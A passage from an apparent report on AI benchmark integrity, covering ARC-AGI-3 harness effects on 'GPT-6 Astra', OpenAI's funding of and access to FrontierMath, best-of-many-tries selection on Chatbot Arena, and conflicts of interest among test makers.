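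If a model does by itself what people once had to tell it to do, the intelligence is no longer in the harness, but it may still have come from people through training. The foundation counts training on large numbers of similar games as another way to prepare a model for the test without making it more generally able. Neither of Astra's scores can show whether such training happened, because a trained habit would help in both setups.

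Much smaller systems scored well in the competition. Frieder reached 75.56% on its public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics processor. Each agent tested ideas in short sequences of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs, which it could consult after losing earlier parts of the conversation. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remained unclaimed. Because these systems were built for the contest, their scores are better evidence of how much a weaker model can gain from well-organized notes than of general intelligence.

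### How to separate the model from its software

Testing several models in all four combinations of OpenAI's two settings would show what each setting contributes. Suppose a model scored 40% with neither setting, 60% with retained reasoning alone, 50% with compaction alone and 90% with both. The settings would add 20 and 10 points separately but 50 together, and the extra 20 points could not be credited to either setting alone. Part of a score may likewise depend on the combination of a model and its harness. The games would also have to be hard enough that no combination scored close to 100%, since the adapter scores are now too close together to reveal much.

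Researchers could test whether a harness contains human intelligence by separating its memory from its advice. One version would let the model keep files and search its history but tell it nothing about how to play. Another would contain Schema's instructions but no extra memory. The researchers would try both versions on new games, designed by people who had seen neither version, and on tasks unrelated to games. If memory alone produced most of the improvement on both the games and the other tasks, the standard harness had been holding the model back. If the improvement depended on the advice and disappeared outside games, the foundation's suspicion would be right.

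People playing in a relay could provide the missing comparison, a human baseline for the standard harness. A new person would make each move, seeing only the recent pictures and the notes left by earlier players. If these teams scored only half as well as individuals, a model's lower score on that harness would be weak evidence about its intelligence. If they scored almost as well, the models' poor results would show a weakness in deciding what to write down.

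### What changed when machines passed

Brockman cited Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result when he announced the "AGI era", according to Information Age. Astra had essentially beaten the test by the criterion in the foundation's paper, which was to match human efficiency, averaged over all the private games, when seeing each game for the first time. On OpenAI's launch page, Kamradt praised how efficiently the model learned to handle new environments. Yet the foundation declined to call Astra AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

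A few months earlier, the foundation had called its data on human players the "receipt" for its claim that AGI had not arrived. It can consistently cite the gap between humans and machines as proof that AGI is absent and still deny that closing the gap proves AGI is present. If AGI requires learning any skill as efficiently as a person, one clear failure rules it out, but success at one kind of game is not enough to establish it. The foundation also says it had warned at launch that a top score would not prove AGI. However, it can no longer use these games as evidence that machines fall short.

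ARC Prize is cautious because the games have fixed rules, a definite goal and a narrow format, whereas the world is complex and open-ended. Toby Walsh similarly told Information Age that the test measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of human intelligence. Both objections are fair against the claim that Astra is AGI, but they do not diminish its performance on games that people find challenging and that every leading model had failed at six months earlier.

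The next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it is meant to examine the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. The foundation thinks the year's mathematical results and ARC-AGI-3 drew on much the same abilities: finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring. In its view, AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. A test of invention would require something that neither the games nor the mathematics did.

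Such a test may be hard to reconcile with the foundation's rule of "easy for humans, hard for AI". It could keep to the rule if it asked for the kinds of things ordinary people invent all the time, such as a game for a bored child or a way to carry too many bags. But in September the foundation was also considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI self-improvement, at which most people have little or no success. If ARC-AGI-4 requires ideas that few people could produce, a machine's failure would still show a limit on what it can do, but it would not show that the machine lacks an ability ordinary people have, as Chollet's criterion for the absence of AGI requires.

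## Whether those who build, fund and sit a test can also judge it

A company that announces a record score has usually chosen which version of its model to test and which results to publish, and it may have paid for the test. Almost everyone agrees that this is a reason to check the score. People disagree about how far to discount a score that no outsider has checked, and about whether the organizations that check scores are independent enough.

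### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The mathematicians signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to discuss the problems by email. Many people assumed that no AI company would see the problems.

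On 20 December 2024, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that o3 could solve over 25% of FrontierMath when it used a lot of computing power. The next-best model had managed about 2%, according to BusinessGhana. On the same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, turned that involvement into a public controversy.

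Epoch AI then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a final 50 that Epoch was still preparing as a holdout set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

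Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologized in a comment on the forum post and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness. He added that OpenAI had agreed not to train models on the problems, but only verbally. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the 25% score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model on the holdout set.

OpenAI staff denied using FrontierMath to guide o3's development in any way, and the claim that they trained on it remains a suspicion. Commenters on the post pointed out that a company with the problems and answers can benefit without training on them, by testing many small experimental models and keeping the design choices that raise the score. This would gradually fit its models to the test.

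*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch published its own FrontierMath result for the released o3 on 18 April 2025. The model scored about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more computing power or different problems. The November 2024 version of FrontierMath had 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

If the larger set included the smaller one, the choice of problems cannot fully explain the gap. A model that solves 25% of 180 problems solves 45, so even if it failed the other 110, it would score 45/290, or about 16%. The model had also changed, since OpenAI said the released o3 had less computing power than the version it tested in December. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which got less attention than the 25%.

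The 25% may therefore have been a real result that customers could not reproduce with the model they could buy. The 10% is good evidence that the released model had not memorized the solutions, because a model that knew most of the answers would have scored far higher. It is weaker evidence about the December version.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to disclose sponsorship publicly. By then, OpenAI had commissioned harder problems for the benchmark.

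### The best of many tries

A company can also get a misleading score without seeing any test questions, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found this practice on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, ten that Google tested in the same period, and none from academic labs.

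Suppose that all the versions are equally good. Each measured score is then the true score plus a random error, and the best of N scores will on average be:

published score = true score + e(N) × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the error, and e(N) is the average maximum of N random draws from a standard bell curve. The table assumes s is 10 points, or a margin of about ±20 points.

| Versions tested | e(N) | Average overstatement |
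|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

Singh and colleagues demonstrated the effect by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them, so publishing the higher score instead of the lower would have moved the model up four places.

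Arena, which operates the site, replied in a statement that the two scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was noise. That was correct, but publishing the best of many tries gives an advantage even when the scores differ only by noise.

Arena's reply about the size of the effect was better. Singh and colleagues put the gain from testing ten versions at about 100 points in one place, and the gain from testing 20 at about 50 in another. Both figures come from simulations and depend on how much the versions are assumed to differ. Arena calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and noted that it fades as new users vote. For example, if the total grew to 12,000 votes, the original 3,000 would be a quarter of it, and about 3 of the 11 points would remain.

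Arena also argued that helping companies find their best model is useful. Its usefulness depends on whether the versions really differ. Suppose their true scores vary with a standard deviation of 25 points and the error is still 10. The highest-scoring of 27 versions would then score about 54 points above the average version, with only about 7 of those points due to luck. The rest would reflect a real preference among Arena's voters, but not necessarily better performance at anything else.

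Singh and colleagues said the testing policy was undisclosed and favoured a few companies. Arena answered that it had published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. The records show that some companies used private testing far more than others, but not that Arena meant to favour them. Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Arena was defending its own policy, and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticized.

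Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address the selection of the best score. Arena later promised to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in, but only if the company had tested more than ten versions at once. By the formula above, a company that tested exactly ten could still gain about 15 points without the label.

Branford and Kraft recount an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

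Outsiders rarely know how many versions of a model a company tried, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how many hidden tries there could be before a published lead was no longer statistically convincing. The number depends on how similar the versions are, because near-copies tend to score alike and are less likely to produce a lucky high score. In their examples, 27 related versions had the same effect as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. They also examined 394 leads between neighbouring models on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, and found that 391 were too small to be statistically convincing even if the company had tried only one version.

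Selection of this kind can easily determine which company comes first, but it matters much less for claims about AGI. The best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months, and no plausible number of lucky tries could explain that increase.

### What companies and journalists report

Even an accurate score can mislead if someone compares it with a score from a different test setup. OpenAI announced in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra that the model had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and The Next Web (2026) compared this with the 7.8% scored by the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score came from the provider adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. Two days later, The Next Web explained the mismatch and acknowledged that its coverage had repeated it.

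In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, or 55 points. The remaining 37 points, about 40% of the apparent gain, came with the change of software. ARC Prize had published and labelled both of Astra's scores on launch day, so the information needed for a fair comparison was already available.

OpenAI also changed some of its own figures. Fortune (2026) reports that the company published the launch post, withdrew it, and later restored it with different evaluation figures that seemed to favour Astra. TNW counted five revised figures. OpenAI first blamed a bug in its publishing system, then an internet outage. It finally said that it could not disclose the reason, but that the reason had nothing to do with the benchmark results.

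The revisions and the changing explanations are documented, but it is only a suspicion that OpenAI withdrew the post to improve the figures. Companies sometimes correct honest mistakes at the last minute. A public list of the old and new figures, with a reason for each change, would have let readers judge for themselves.

### The interests of the people who make the tests

Test makers have interests too. Arena began as a university project, but by June 2026 its annualized revenue from evaluations sold to AI companies and other businesses was $100 million, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Roof and Drew report in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. Arena therefore ranks companies that pay it, but it also has a strong reason to rank them honestly,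 since a ranking nobody trusts would be worth little to its customers.

The ARC Prize Foundation accepts donations, works with partners, and benefits when a famous company uses its test. OpenAI benefits from the foundation's approval and quoted Greg Kamradt's praise for Astra in its launch post. The foundation also chooses the tasks for its own prize competitions.

ARC Prize's co-founders, Chollet and Knoop, also started an AI company, Ndea, in 2025. The company combines neural networks with program synthesis, which Chollet has long recommended. If tests show that ordinary language models lack something important, Ndea's approach looks more promising.

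These interests are not evidence that anyone has altered a score or designed a task unfairly. The foundation itself published Astra's 99.9%, even though the score deprived it of its best evidence that machines still fell short of people. Chollet's interests are more likely to affect how he interprets results, for instance when he described o3's chains of reasoning as a kind of program. Readers can evaluate that interpretation without knowing about his company.

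### Benchmarks as instruments of power

Branford and Kraft worry more about the influence of people who decide what to measure than about false scores. A high score on a well-known benchmark brings a lab prestige, citations and trust, so researchers work to improve their scores on it. Those who choose the benchmark therefore influence what other researchers work on. Rich companies gain the most, because they can afford the computing power to compete and can turn a record score into sales.

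One of Branford and Kraft's examples is that most popular benchmarks test only English, so a team that greatly improves AI for a language with few speakers may get little recognition. The team can create its own benchmark, but it can't make others care about it. Branford and Kraft think this can happen without bad intentions, through many choices that each seem reasonable, such as testing a new model on the same benchmark as its competitors.

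A defender of benchmarks can reply that shared tests also limit companies' power. Without them, the public would have to rely on demonstrations the companies chose. Epoch could challenge the impression left by OpenAI's 25% because it had a test to run the released model on. Branford and Kraft therefore go too far when they write that the FrontierMath deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". Epoch had kept the right to publish its own results, and used it to report a score less than half its sponsor's.

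But this reply addresses only the worry about false claims. A test can measure mathematical ability very well and still draw attention away from abilities nobody has paid to measure. Checking results is also expensive. One of ARC Prize's runs of Astra, at medium effort in the standard harness, cost $48,090, far more than most university groups could spend on a single score.

### How well the safeguards work

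The usual safeguards are hidden test sets, tests run by outsiders, and rules fixed in advance. Hidden test sets make memorization harder, but there is little evidence that they have wider benefits, and Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that hidden sets prevent saturation.

FrontierMath's holdout set has two weaknesses. OpenAI receives the problems without the solutions, so it could in principle work out the answers. The set is also small. If a model were expected to score about 25% on both the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has and the 50 others, its two scores would often differ by several points by chance. Only a gap of about 13 points or more would be convincing evidence of an unfair advantage. The holdout could therefore expose wholesale memorization but would probably miss a modest benefit from access.

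Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between eight leading models' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and the scores from its own runs. The largest overstatement was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, so Meta's reported score was believable here, even though LeCun had criticized the company's Arena results.

Developers had reported their own scores for seven of the models, and these were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, a difference that chance could easily produce. The comparison is evidence against large exaggerations on this test, but it covers only one model per company, and Epoch's margins of error were too wide to detect small exaggerations. Independent testing also can't show whether a company has trained its model on similar questions, because the model would do well no matter who ran the test.

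Fixing the rules in advance prevents people from choosing the most flattering method after they see the results. ARC Prize has not always done this. It changed the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 soon after launch and introduced the provider adapter scores together with Astra's record, though it disclosed both changes.

Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena limit companies to testing about three versions at a time and permanently publish every score. By the formula above, the limit would reduce the average overstatement from 20 points to 8 for a company that would otherwise have tested 27 equally good versions. Publishing every score would help more, because readers could see how many tries a record had taken. OpenAI similarly disclosed, with its October 2026 mathematics papers, how many problems the model had tried.
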